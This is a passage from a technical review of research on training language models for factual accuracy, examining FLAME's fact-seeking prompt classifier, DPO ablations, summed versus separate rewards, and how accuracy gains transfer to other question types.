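| Sorted by the classifier | 51.2 | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 |

Sorting the prompts beat the random mixture by 3.6 points of win rate and 1.1 points of precision. This fits the argument for sorting, since the random mixture brings back human answers to fact-seeking prompts and replaces some human-written stories with ones the model wrote.

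Little of the accuracy gain came from the classifier. Sorted SFT was 4.8 points more precise than the model trained on human answers, but the random mixture, which included self-written answers without sorting the prompts, was already 3.7 points more precise. The classifier mainly restored the helpfulness lost by training on self-written answers.

Even that is uncertain, because the 3.6-point gap in win rate could be chance. The standard error of the difference is at most about 2.5 points if the two models' wins are independent, and smaller if both tend to win on the same prompts. The 1.1-point gap on 183 biographies could also be chance. The win-rate gap is more believable because both runs that used self-written answers on creative prompts lost some helpfulness. The win rate of the model trained only on its own answers also fell below 50%.

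### Preference training without the classifier

The equivalent test for DPO was to build factuality pairs from every prompt. Lin and colleagues started from the ordinary SFT model and kept the helpfulness pairs. The first, second and fourth rows below repeat runs from the main comparison. (The paper gives the second model's biography precision as 44.9 in one place and 45.0 in another.)

| Pairs used in DPO | Win rate | Biography precision | Correct / false claims |
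|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 50.0 | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Helpfulness, plus factuality on fact-seeking prompts | 51.7 | 45.0 | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| Helpfulness, plus factuality on every prompt | 46.8 | 46.8 | 21.7 / 25.3 |
| Factuality on fact-seeking prompts only | 40.8 | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 |

Without the classifier, the DPO model was 1.8 points more precise on biographies, but its win rate was 4.9 points lower. These results support the claim that sorting protects helpfulness while slightly lowering accuracy. That is narrower than the claim in Lin and colleagues' introduction that "identifying fact-based instructions is the key to factual alignment".

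The extra accuracy came from shorter biographies. Without the classifier, the model made five fewer false claims and two fewer true ones per biography. One would expect this if pairs from stories and advice taught the model to make fewer claims everywhere.

The gain on biographies is still odd, because the unsorted run probably trained less on fact-seeking prompts. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs in that run, but the classifier found that roughly a third of the prompts in the SFT data were fact-seeking. If the same was true of the factuality pairs, and those pairs again made up half of the training examples, accuracy training on fact-seeking prompts would have fallen from half of all examples to about a sixth. Greater variety may have helped too, since the sorted run had only 3,315 factuality pairs and went through each of them almost five times.

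A loss of 4.9 points is about twice the largest plausible standard error, so it is more likely to be real than the SFT gap. If sorting works as intended, the unsorted model should have lost ground on stories, advice and similar requests, which make up about 70% of AlpacaEval. A loss confined to those prompts would have to be about seven points to lower the overall win rate by 4.9. Lin and colleagues don't report separate win rates for the two kinds of prompt, so the result is equally consistent with the unsorted model becoming terser on every prompt and losing points because the judge favors longer answers.

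It is also unclear whether the classifier did anything that a different mixture of pairs would not. The second and fourth rows both use sorted factuality pairs, which make up half of the training examples in one and all of them in the other. A straight line between those two results gives a precision of about 45.9% at a win rate of 46.8%. The unsorted run's precision was 46.8%, slightly better than the line. A developer who wanted more accuracy might therefore have done no better by raising the share of sorted factuality pairs than by dropping the classifier. Sorting would look better if the real trade-off curved above the line, which is possible, but the paper has no runs in between.

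The evidence from the ablations about full FLAME has two further gaps. Lin and colleagues report accuracy for both ablations only on biographies, the set where the factuality pairs helped least. They also removed the classifier from only one stage at a time, so FLAME with no sorting remains untested. Amatya and colleagues, whose retrained FLAME won only 37.7% of comparisons with standard training, do not report rerunning the classifier test.

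### One summed score or two kinds of pair

Lin and colleagues used a classifier because, they argued, different prompts call for different skills. They made separate pairs for helpfulness and factuality because, in their view, a single reward number tends to underrate accuracy. They tested this second claim by changing how they ranked the answers to each fact-seeking prompt.

In one variant, the score for an answer was its helpfulness score plus five times its factuality score, so that 20 points of precision were worth one point of helpfulness. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. For the four invented coffee answers, the sums are:

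- A: 4.67 + 5 × 0.75 = 8.42
- B: 4.33 + 5 × 0.50 = 6.83
- C: 4.33 + 5 × 0.80 = 8.33
- D: 4.00 + 5 × 0.90 = 8.50

Summing the scores gives D over B, the same factuality pair that the original recipe picks. The two methods differ when the grades shift. If one grading of D drops by a point, the original recipe discards the pair because the gap in helpfulness is too wide. With summed scores, D falls to 8.17 and the pair becomes A over B, so training still penalizes the least accurate answer. Summing also keeps almost twice as many pairs.

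The extra pairs made almost no difference. The summed score gave a win rate of 50.1% and a biography precision of 45.1%, compared with 51.7% and 44.9% for the original ranking. A third variant paired any two answers to the same prompt if their precision differed by at least 20 points, and kept the limit on the helpfulness gap. It produced 5,126 pairs and gave a win rate of 50.7% and a precision of 45.0%. All of these differences could easily be due to chance.

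In the first version of the paper, Lin and colleagues concluded only that the alternatives brought no obvious gain in accuracy and slightly reduced helpfulness. The conference version adds that a single reward might improve both accuracy and helpfulness, and that developers could use one in reinforcement learning. This is a considerable concession, because the paper presents separate rewards as the answer to one of its two main problems.

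The test doesn't fully settle the matter, because the summed score seems to have changed only how the factuality pairs were ranked. The ordinary helpfulness pairs apparently stayed in the training data, so the model was still trained separately on helpfulness. The sum also combines scores from two different graders, whereas Lin and colleagues criticize rewards in which one grader gives a single overall mark that may barely reflect a wrong date.

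The near-tie suggests that a developer needs to measure accuracy separately but can then add it to the helpfulness score without much loss, as Meta's combined reward does. On this evidence, the two approaches are more similar than they first appear, and they differ mainly in online training and in which prompts they use.

All three ways of ranking answers used the classifier to select prompts. The 6,340 summed-score pairs equal 32% of the roughly 20,000 prompts, the same share that the classifier marked as fact-seeking in the SFT data. Changing the ranking moved the win rate by at most 1.6 points and precision by 0.2, much less than taking pairs from every prompt did. The choice of prompts appears to matter more than the formula for ranking answers.

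### The untuned model still wrote more accurate biographies

Lin and colleagues also had the pretrained Llama-2 70B write the same 183 biographies, given five examples. It reached 53.1% precision, higher than any fine-tuned model in the paper. Sorted SFT, the best of the fine-tuned models on this test, reached 49.5%, and full FLAME reached 47.9%. In the pilot study on the 7B model, DPO on the model's own ranked biographies did beat the untuned model, but that run used only biographies for training.

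Lin and colleagues suggest that the gap may be an example of the "alignment tax", a loss of accuracy on knowledge tests that the InstructGPT paper reported after preference training. Length is another likely cause. The untuned model made 15.3 correct and 13.5 false claims per biography, while FLAME made 25.9 correct and 28.5 false ones.

Whether the untuned model or FLAME is better depends on how much detail a reader expects. Calculated from those averages, F1@K is about 0.69 for the untuned model and 0.65 for FLAME when $K$ is 15, but 0.63 and 0.65 when $K$ is 20. The untuned model also needs sample answers in its prompt, and the paper gives no win rate for it, so it is not an alternative to FLAME as a general assistant. But its score shows that the 70B model could already write more precise biographies than FLAME did, at least when it wrote less.

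## How reliably fact-seeking prompts can be identified

The ablations tested FLAME's classifier, mistakes included, and Lin and colleagues do not report its accuracy. They do give the question put to the classifier, ten of its answers and the results of a failed attempt to classify single sentences. Two later teams that needed fact-seeking prompts also describe how they looked for them. This evidence shows what kinds of mistakes to expect and roughly how much harm they do, but not the error rate.

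### The Wikipedia question

FLAME's classifier is the ordinary SFT model, which must say yes or no to whether answering a request needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. Its prompt contains no definition of factual knowledge and no worked examples. The prompt also leaves out the human answer that Open Assistant stores with each request, so the model judges from the request alone. These are the ten verdicts that Lin and colleagues print:

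| Wikipedia needed | Wikipedia not needed |
|---|---|
| Information about the Commodore 64 | How a child would feel after falling on its face |
| Solving a cubic equation step by step by Cardano's method | A dinner-table story with a zombie and an ethernet cable |
| A brief history of coffee | A story about a pig who goes to the moon |
| The principles of UHPLC-MS, a laboratory technique | Whether the internet's focus on engagement causes most of its problems |
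| The significance of the American Revolution | What went into the model's own creation |

Most of these are easy, but the verdicts on the cubic equation and on the model's creation are both doubtful.

The user wants to solve $x^3+2x^2-x-1=0$. Wikipedia describes Cardano's method, so "yes" is a defensible answer to the classification question as worded. But a good response is a calculation, and an encyclopedia can't confirm the arithmetic for one particular equation. The model's attempt printed in the paper concludes that 1 is a root, which is wrong because $1+2-1-1=1$. FLAME's checker would compare that claim with ten Wikipedia passages, presumably about cubic equations in general, so its verdict would be a guess. Training on factuality pairs ranked by such guesses teaches the model very little about truth.

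The question about the model's creation has the opposite problem. A good answer consists almost entirely of facts that a language model can easily invent, such as who built the model and on what data. Because the classifier labeled the question as not fact-seeking, the SFT stage keeps the human-written answer, which may well contain facts the model never learned. The DPO stage then ranks the model's own answers only by helpfulness, so a detailed invented history could rank above a short, honest one.

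One problem is that FLAME uses a single classification of each prompt to make two decisions. The developer needs to know in SFT whether a human answer would teach the model unfamiliar facts, and in DPO whether the checker can score the model's answers. The same classification works for both decisions on a question about the history of coffee, but not on a question about a town's parking rules or the settings of an obscure program. The model may not know those facts and Wikipedia may not list them, so the developer would want to drop the human answer but could not trust the accuracy score. Asking the model two separate questions would take little extra compute, but FLAME does not test this.

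### Requests that need both facts and argument

Some requests can't be correctly classified as either fact-seeking or not. Suppose a user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of longer school lunch breaks, with statistics. The statistics should be true, but the rest of the essay is argument that no source could confirm. The table below shows three invented essays of 20 statements each, and its last two columns give each essay's precision under two ways of counting.

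| Essay | True statistics | Invented statistics | Arguments | Every statement counted | Checkable claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: well argued, accurate | 4 | 0 | 16 | 20% | 100% |
| B: well argued, made up | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| C: mostly a list of figures | 10 | 2 | 8 | 50% | 83% |

If the classifier labels the prompt as not fact-seeking, training does not distinguish A from B, because no point on FLAME's helpfulness scale depends on truth. If it labels the prompt as fact-seeking, the ranking depends on how the checker handles arguments. FLAME's checker splits every sentence into claims, so it would probably mark most of the arguments as unsupported and rank C first. That would train the model to replace persuasion with figures, some of them false. A checker that extracts only verifiable claims, as VeriScore is designed to do, would rank A first.

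The question about the internet's focus on engagement is a milder case. It asks for an opinion, but a good answer would probably cite some evidence, which goes unchecked because the classifier labeled the prompt as not fact-seeking.

### Sorting the sentences as well

Lin and colleagues scored only the factual sentences in an answer, since a reply about the Commodore 64, for example, might open with "Of course", which no one needs to check. They had the ordinary SFT model judge whether each sentence contained factual knowledge from Wikipedia, and left out of the factuality score the sentences that didn't. The table compares the result with two runs from the earlier ablations. All of them started from the ordinary SFT model.

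| Pairs used in DPO | Win rate | Biography precision | Correct / false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 50.0 | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Plus factuality, all sentences checked | 51.7 | 45.0 | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| Plus factuality, only "factual" sentences checked | 51.3 | 42.9 | 25.5 / 36.8 |

The sentence filter removed most of the gain from the factuality pairs and left more false claims per biography than training without them. This result comes from a single run, but a rise of 6.5 false claims per biography is large compared with the other differences in these experiments.

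Lin and colleagues suspect that the sentence classifier was too inaccurate, and they show how it labeled the sentences in three answers. In the answers about the Commodore 64 and the American Revolution, it labeled about 17 of 19 sentences correctly. Its two clear mistakes were to skip claims that should be fact-checked, one that the Commodore 128 succeeded the 64 and the other that skirmishes with British troops grew into full-scale war.

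A few filtering mistakes can reverse a ranking. Suppose one answer has two false claims out of ten and another has one out of ten. The second should rank higher, scoring 90% to the first's 80%. But if the filter drops the sentence containing both of the first answer's false claims, the first answer scores 100% and becomes the preferred one.

The filter may also have hurt even when it worked as intended. Padding such as praise for the human spirit counts against an answer when the checker reads every sentence, and the filter removes that penalty. Total claims per biography rose from 54 to about 62, which fits either explanation.

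The filter and the prompt classifier disagreed on the cubic equation. The same model classified the request as needing Wikipedia but labeled six of the answer's seven sentences as containing no Wikipedia knowledge. The one sentence it passed to the checker lists the final roots, which are wrong and unlikely to appear in Wikipedia.

VeriScore includes a similar filter in its claim-extraction step, which does better but still makes errors. Amatya and colleagues had two annotators label 300 claims that VeriScore extracted, and both judged that 24 of them were not claims. The sample had equal numbers from each model and was balanced between supported and unsupported claims, so this 8% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary answers.

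### What each mistake costs

A false positive is a creative or opinion prompt that the classifier marks as fact-seeking. If the prompt asks for a story, SFT uses ten stories written by the pretrained model in place of the one written by a person. In DPO, the false positive adds a factuality pair for a story with perhaps one checkable claim, so the ranking is mostly noise or favours the story that invents least. FLAME oversamples the factuality pairs, which gives each wrong pair more influence on training. The limit on the helpfulness gap removes some of these pairs, those in which the more "accurate" story is much less helpful.

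When the classifier misses a fact-seeking prompt, that prompt gets a human answer in SFT and only a helpfulness pair in DPO, which is the standard training that made the model state more false claims. Scattered misses may matter little, because the model can still learn caution from the fact-seeking prompts that the classifier caught. It is more worrying if the classifier consistently misses one kind of request, such as questions about software, because the model then gets no accuracy training on that kind.

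False positives can be numerous even when the classifier is good. Take the 3,200 prompts in FLAME's SFT data, suppose that exactly 1,013 are truly fact-seeking, and assume the classifier is right 90% of the time on each kind:

| | Classifier answers yes | Classifier answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-seeking | 912 | 101 | 1,013 |
| Other | 219 | 1,968 | 2,187 |
| Total | 1,131 | 2,069 | 3,200 |

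The classifier marked 1,013 prompts as fact-seeking. If it is 90% accurate, which is an assumption, the true number of fact-seeking prompts would be about 866, and 23% of the marked prompts would not be fact-seeking. If 1,013 were instead the true number, a 90% accurate classifier would mark 1,131 prompts as fact-seeking, and 219 of them, about 19%, would not be.

FLAME's reported parity in helpfulness is compatible with a fairly poor classifier. If a 90% accurate classifier drew 19% of the factuality pairs from the wrong prompts, about one in ten DPO examples would be misplaced, since factuality pairs are half the total. In the run with no classifier, roughly a third of all examples would have been misplaced, and the win rate fell by 4.9 points. If the loss is proportional to the number of misplaced examples, the 90% accurate classifier would lower the win rate by about 1.4 points. The AlpacaEval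 win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so a loss that small could go unnoticed.

The share of wrong prompts also depends on how common fact-seeking prompts are. If they make up a fraction $p$ of the collection, and the classifier is right with probability $a$ on each kind, the share of yes answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-a)(1-p)}{(1-a)(1-p)+a\,p}.$$

With $a=0.9$ and $p=0.32$, this gives the 19% above. If only 10% of prompts sought facts ($p=0.1$), the same classifier would do much worse, at 50%.

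### Consistent counts and unknown accuracy

The number of prompts the classifier selects is at least fairly stable. On AlpacaEval, it selected 241 prompts for Lin and colleagues and 253 for Amatya and colleagues, who had to rebuild the method because Lin and colleagues released neither their code nor their trained models.

The two runs must have disagreed on at least 12 prompts, and they could have disagreed on far more despite their similar totals. Even identical lists would only show that the verdicts are repeatable, because both runs used the same question and would share any mistake caused by its wording.

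Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use FLAME's list of 241 prompts as one of their six test sets, under the name AlpacaFact. Any kind of fact-seeking request that Llama-2 failed to identify in 2024 is therefore also missing from a test of later methods.

The FAVA and FACTORY test sets could be used to estimate the classifier's miss rate. FAVA consists of information-seeking requests, and people verified the prompts in FACTORY, so every "no" on these sets would be a miss. The sets contain no stories or opinion questions, so they can't be used to measure false positives, which the calculation above suggests are the larger group. To measure those, someone would have to label an ordinary mixture of prompts by hand.

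### Picking prompts out of real conversations

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote FLAME, first tried to collect training prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. As in FLAME, they asked a language model to pick out the fact-seeking prompts, but they found that it could not do this reliably and that many of the selected prompts were low-quality.

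This is the most direct report of failure from people who knew the method well, but it is short. The paper doesn't give an error rate or name the model that sorted the prompts, and "low-quality" may mean that some prompts were vague or badly written, which is a fault in the collection rather than the classifier. The base rate could also explain part of the failure. Open Assistant's volunteers wrote prompts for training an assistant, whereas WildChat's users asked for whatever they wanted, so a smaller share of WildChat's prompts may have sought facts.

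Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also needed less from a classifier than FLAME did. FLAME sorts a fixed set of prompts and trains on all of them, so the model is affected both when the classifier misses a fact-seeking prompt and when it wrongly labels another prompt as fact-seeking. The team trains only on fact-seeking prompts and needed a few thousand from a very large pool. They might have used a stricter test that accepted only clear cases, even if it missed most of the suitable prompts. They don't report trying this, and chose to have a model write the prompts.

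### Writing the prompts instead

Llama 4 Maverick, a larger Meta model, wrote 7,000 new prompts. For each request, the researchers gave it six examples. Four came from WildChat and showed what real users ask and how they phrase it. The other two showed what it means for a good answer to depend on facts. These came from the part of LongFact not used for testing; LongFact is the collection of questions that GPT-4 wrote about specific objects and concepts. The new prompts were meant to combine both qualities.

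Having a model write the fact-seeking questions avoids the classification problem, because the model doesn't have to work out what someone else meant. Most of the eight randomly chosen examples in the paper are clearly fact-seeking, such as questions about how saltwater intrusion barriers protect freshwater aquifers, what a DNS resolver does, and how OLED and QLED displays differ. One asks what a typical day is like for a professional beekeeper, and the answer is harder to check because many different descriptions would be reasonable.

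The drawback is that the prompts lack variety. All eight are single, well-formed questions that start with "how", "what" or "why" and ask for an explanation. None names a person, supplies background, sets a format or asks for an essay. Eight out of 7,000 is a tiny sample, but the instructions to Llama 4 would also narrow the selection, because they call for prompts where accuracy is a main part of quality. Mixed requests like the lunch-break essay would rarely appear, so the model would get little direct training in using true statistics while arguing a case.

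Moving away from natural prompts seems to have done little harm on plain factual questions. The online-trained model's precision rose by about 24 points on the hardest questions in FactBench, which takes its prompts from real chatbot conversations. It rose by 19 points on LongFact, the source of two of the six examples. The training prompts therefore didn't have to resemble the test prompts closely. Neither number measures accuracy in essays or stories, which the paper doesn't report separately.

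### Judging the answer instead of the prompt

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also starts from WildChat but applies the test to the chatbot's answers, which WildChat stores along with the users' requests. Chen, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 pick out conversations whose answers contain verifiable facts. They also used the stored answer as the query for the Google search that supplies the verifier's web pages.

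Judging the answer is easier than judging the prompt, because the model can read the reply instead of predicting what a good one would contain. The extremes should be easy to tell apart, since Song and colleagues found far more verifiable claims in GPT-4's biographies than in its stories. This method also includes mixed requests such as the lunch-break essay, which would qualify because of its statistics.

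The method has weaknesses of its own:

- The verdict depends on the chatbot that happened to answer. If it refused, or gave a vague reply to a question that needed facts, the prompt drops out.
- A story set in a real place can contain enough true detail to qualify, although the user wanted fiction.
- The rule that each prompt needs at least three reliable web pages removes prompts on obscure subjects, where models are most likely to invent things.

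For the question about the model's own creation, the stored answer would name OpenAI as the assistant's developer, so the search would return pages about OpenAI. The model in training is Qwen, which Alibaba makes. If it correctly named Alibaba, the verifier might mark the answer as contradicting those pages and award no points.

The harm from these mistakes depends on the reward. The all-or-nothing reward penalizes only contradictions, and the verifier is also given the user's request. A pure story let through by mistake will usually contradict nothing, so all eight of the model's attempts would get the full point and online training would have nothing to reinforce. The prompt wastes some computing time but does little harm. Under FLAME's recipe, the same story would yield a factuality pair whenever the checker scored two versions differently, and DPO would train on it.

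Chen, Asai and colleagues don't report how accurately GPT-4.1 selected fact-seeking prompts, and the original paper doesn't make the exact selection criterion clear. The appendix has a heading for the selection prompt, but the text under it is a copy of the prompt for checking whether search results support a claim. Their results can't show whether GPT-4.1's selection was better than FLAME's, because the two methods also differ in starting model, reward and training method.

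## Effects beyond the prompts that were trained

Even a perfect classifier would control only which prompts enter accuracy training. The training changes weights that the model uses for every request, so it can also alter stories and advice. It can also fail to improve answers to factual questions that differ from those in the training set.

### Answer length on the other prompts

Lin and colleagues checked for spillover by measuring answer length. They don't state the unit, but the answers they print suggest it is characters. The "other prompts" column below is calculated from their averages by excluding the 241 fact-seeking prompts from AlpacaEval's 805.

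| Llama-2 70B model | AlpacaEval, all | AlpacaEval, fact-seeking | AlpacaEval, other prompts | Biographies | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 897 | 969 | 866 | 1,221 | 912 |
| Then helpfulness pairs | 1,470 | 1,586 | 1,420 | 1,494 | 1,540 |
| Then factuality pairs only | 1,160 | 1,192 | 1,146 | 1,166 | 1,104 |
| Then both kinds | 1,474 | 1,528 | 1,451 | 1,395 | 1,422 |

Adding factuality pairs to the helpfulness pairs barely changed the average answer length on AlpacaEval (1,474 against 1,470) but shortened answers on the three fact-seeking sets by 4% to 8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the factuality pairs mainly affect fact-seeking prompts. The lengths from this mixed run support that conclusion, since answers to the other prompts grew by only about 2%. The paper gives no lengths for the full recipe, which starts from sorted SFT.

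In the run on factuality pairs alone, every preference pair came from a fact-seeking prompt, yet answers to the other AlpacaEval prompts grew by about 32%, compared with 23% for the fact-seeking ones. Restricting the training data therefore didn't confine the effect to fact-seeking prompts. In the mixed run, answers to the other prompts most likely stayed about the same length because the helpfulness pairs covered those prompts too. If so, a developer who sorted the prompts but left out the general data would lose most of the protection against changes to other answers. The all-or-nothing method has no such data and relies on its KL penalty instead. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports small changes on general tests with that method.

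Length is a crude measure, however, because a story can get worse without getting shorter. Generation limits also hide differences in length between long answers. The limit cut off all three answers that Lin and colleagues print to a question about Broadway actors.

### Misconceptions, exams and arithmetic

Lin and colleagues also ran three standard tests. On TruthfulQA, they scored the models' free-form answers by word overlap with the reference answers, using BLEU and ROUGE. After ordinary SFT, adding factuality pairs to the helpfulness pairs raised BLEU from 0.03 to 0.15 and ROUGE from 0.54 to 0.80. After sorted SFT, the same addition raised BLEU from 0.07 to 0.20 and ROUGE from 0.91 to 0.96.

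All four changes are in the right direction, but the measures are a poor guide to accuracy. Meta's chat model, which had the lowest precision on biographies, scored 0.21 and 1.16, better than the full FLAME model on both. Answer length also affects the scores. Lin and colleagues suggest this is why DPO tended to lower BLEU while raising ROUGE.

The training made no clear difference on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. All eight models fell between 29.9% and 32.2% on the main score, which has a standard error of about 1.6 points with 817 questions. The full FLAME model and the standard one both scored 30.5%.

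The remaining two tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. FLAME scored 69.1% on MMLU against 69.3% for standard training, and 58.2% on GSM8K against 59.3%. Both drops are small enough to be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues attribute the flat results to having trained for long answers when these tests need short ones. Part of the reason may simply be that a model can raise the precision of a biography by leaving out uncertain claims, but leaving things out doesn't help on an exam question with four options. FLAME may have made the model more selective about what it states without increasing its knowledge.

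### Saying less about obscure people

Lin and colleagues conclude that the FLAME model stays detailed on most requests and gives less detail where the answer depends on knowledge it probably lacks. Its biographies fit this conclusion, since it wrote a short one of the actress Marianne McAndrew and a full one of a well-known actor.

Suppose the model writes four biographies of someone it barely knows. Most of the specific claims will be wrong, so the biography with the fewest specifics will usually have the highest precision and become the preferred answer in the factuality pairs. For a famous person, most of the specifics are right, and a detailed biography can be preferred. Over thousands of pairs, a model could learn to give details only when it is fairly sure of them, which would also be useful on topics that never appeared in training.

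Two people are weak evidence for this, though. The ordinary SFT model also wrote a short account of McAndrew, so the FLAME model may only have avoided the longer answers that come from training on helpfulness pairs. The FLAME model's account was also still fairly specific, including a later career as a real estate agent in California.

### Training on biographies, testing on other questions

If accuracy training teaches a general habit, its gains should carry over to other factual questions. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tested this by training on biographies alone. They had two chat models write several biographies of each of a list of famous people, ranked them by FActScore, and got about 2,750 preference pairs per model. They then trained each model with DPO and with four other preference methods, and tested the results on four sets of prompts:

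- 44 biographies
- 100 open-ended requests for information from FAVA
- 986 questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize)
- 946 questions that need only a few words, such as which languages the actress Mila Kunis spoke as a child

The table gives factual precision for the first two sets and accuracy for the others. The last figure in each cell is the average over all five training methods.

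| Test set | Llama-2 7B: start / DPO / average | Llama-3 8B: start / DPO / average |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1 / 87.4 / 86.5 | 86.4 / 91.9 / 88.4 |
| FAVA | 60.4 / 62.4 / 62.5 | 69.1 / 72.3 / 70.4 |
| False premises | 23.0 / 36.2 / 37.5 | 82.9 / 56.0 / 63.0 |
| Short questions | 68.1 / 65.1 / 64.6 | 74.3 / 70.2 / 67.7 |

The gains partly carried over to other long answers. With DPO, the gain on FAVA was 38% of the gain on biographies for Llama-2 and 57% for Llama-3, though these shares are rough because there were only 44 and 100 test prompts. On short questions, accuracy fell for both models under all five methods, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

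On false-premise prompts, Llama-2 improved under every method, while Llama-3 got much worse under four of the five. The paper gives 8.47% as the largest drop, which matches the fall in one Llama-3 model's average over the four test sets. On false premises alone, that model fell from 82.9% to 47.3%. These prompts are also fact-seeking, so accuracy training on one kind of fact-seeking prompt can make a model less accurate on another.

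Yuan and colleagues consider two explanations. The training might have taught the model something irrelevant, such as a vague style, that did harm elsewhere (over-alignment), or it might have changed the model too little outside biographies (under-alignment). To decide between them, they checked whether the untuned model, given the same preceding text, would have ranked each token that the tuned Llama-2 wrote lower. Such shifted tokens were about three times as common in biographies as in FAVA answers, so they conclude that under-alignment is the main problem.

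That explains the small gain on FAVA, but it can't explain a 36-point drop, because a model whose behaviour had barely changed would have kept its score. The analysis covered only Llama-2 on the two long-answer sets, so it doesn't explain what went wrong with Llama-3.

Their remedy was to add a different kind of training question. They split the biographies into single claims, asked the model many times whether each claim was true, and kept the claims on which its answers disagreed. Each of these claims became a training pair with the correct verdict as the preferred answer. Adding 2,063 such pairs to Llama-3's DPO training raised accuracy on short questions from 70.2% to 77.3%, above its level before training. Accuracy on false premises rose from 56.0% to 67.3%, still well below its level before training. The new pairs also lowered precision on FAVA from 72.3% to 69.5%.

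Simply adding more biography pairs didn't help. For Llama-2, the biography and FAVA scores soon stopped rising, and accuracy on short questions dropped sharply.

### Many topics or many questions

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between topics using a version of DPO that scores sentences separately. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of everything in the preferred answer, including its errors. If that answer is a mostly correct biography of Marie Curie that wrongly says she died in London, the model learns that error too. Ordinary DPO also lowers the probability of the true sentences in the rejected answer.

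The fix uses the fact that $g(y)$, the rise in an answer's log-probability, is the sum of the rises for its sentences $s_i$, each given the text before it. Gu and colleagues have a model label every sentence as true or false, then keep only part of each sum:

$$g_{\text{mask}}(y_w)=\sum_{s_i\ \text{true}} g(s_i),\qquad g_{\text{mask}}(y_l)=\sum_{s_j\ \text{false}} g(s_j)$$

The rest of the DPO loss is unchanged. Training now raises the probability of the true sentences in the preferred answer and lowers that of the false sentences in the rejected one. It skips the sentence about London, whereas FactAlign's sentence loss would lower its probability.

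They trained Llama-3.1 8B on 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics, and tested it on 177 questions about topics outside the training set. The share of sentences that their labelling model labelled true rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO. The same model was also used to choose the training pairs, so FActScore is the fairer test. FActScore precision rose from 19.4% to 25.6%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary DPO.

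Biographies were a new kind of request for this model, and precision on them rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Much of the gain came from making fewer claims. False claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Tian and colleagues' method, which Gu and colleagues ran on the same starting model, reached 38.0% precision and kept 15.9 correct claims. With $K$ set to 17, about the starting model's count of correct claims, F1@K is roughly 0.54 for Tian and colleagues' method and 0.51 for Mask-DPO.

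The experiment on training set size matters more for sorting. Gu and colleagues reduced the data either by dropping topics or by asking fewer questions about each topic. The scores are again the share of sentences judged true on unseen topics.

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| 5,364 | 71.6% | 73.0% |
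| 8,046 (full set) | 77.5% | 77.5% |

With the number of questions held equal, covering more topics improved results by 4.0 points in the smallest sets and 1.5 points in the middle-sized ones. The last third of the topics still added 6 points, so the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

Gu and colleagues suspect that training on one topic mostly improves similar topics, because models tend to confuse related subjects. They split the training topics into a group close to the test topics and a group far from them, measuring distance with the model's own internal representations. The model scored 73.4% after training on the near group and 68.9% after training on the far group. When they measured distance with other models' representations, the gap was under one point, about the same as between two random groups. With a different starting model the gap was 2.4 points, so the effect is real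 but modest at best. Training on the far group still produced about four fifths of the near group's gain over the untrained model, so within this one style of question, accuracy training carried over well to distant topics.

### Between short and long answers

A model's short and long answers can differ even on the same fact. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tested models on the same factual questions in simple and in more complex queries. When the two answers matched in correctness, usually both were wrong. This makes it less surprising that better biographies didn't lead to better short answers.

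Transfer in the other direction, from short-form to long-form questions, is harder to judge. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models online on both kinds of question. The reward for short-form questions was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. The reward for long-form questions was all-or-nothing, minus small penalties for bad formatting and thin content. On biographies, the smaller model, Qwen3 4B, increased its share of correct claims from 28.7% to 75.7%, but its claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0 and it refused about 30% of requests.

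Wang and colleagues attribute these refusals to caution that the model learned on short questions and carried over to long ones. Their experiment can't show that, because the model was also trained on long questions, and the reward for long answers favours refusing. The judge is instructed to pass any sentence that needs no evidence, so "I don't know" would satisfy the accuracy check and lose at most 0.2 for thin content. A full biography with one false claim would score zero or less.

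A side experiment by Wang and colleagues is a cleaner test. They added an explicit instruction to admit ignorance to half of the training prompts, then left it out of every test prompt. Accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. The model had learned to admit ignorance only when the prompt told it to, so they advise developers to keep the instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation).

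### How broad the fact-seeking set must be

For long answers, breadth of topic seems to matter most. A developer who can check answers to 3,000 prompts should probably spread them over 3,000 subjects. FactAlign's smaller gain on held-out topics also suggests that breadth matters. Running a classifier over a large and varied collection of user requests provides this breadth with little extra work, which favours sorting existing requests over building a set of prompts around 38 topics.

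Breadth of topic won't make up for missing kinds of question. The set should also include short questions and questions with false premises, and some of each should come without any instruction to be careful. FLAME's classifier would accept such prompts, because its question is about the knowledge an answer needs and not about the answer's length. The difficulty comes in ranking the answers. A one-claim answer has a precision of either 0% or 100%, so four answers yield a useful pair only if some are right and some are wrong. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the chance of that is

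$$1-p^4-(1-p)^4.$$

This is 88% when $p$ is one half but 19% when $p$ is 5%. Short questions on obscure subjects would therefore produce few pairs unless the developer sampled many more answers to each. Training on them would also require ranking an answer that admits ignorance above a wrong one, which plain factual precision doesn't do. Amatya and colleagues' retrained FLAME declined more short questions than its starting model but answered no more of them correctly.

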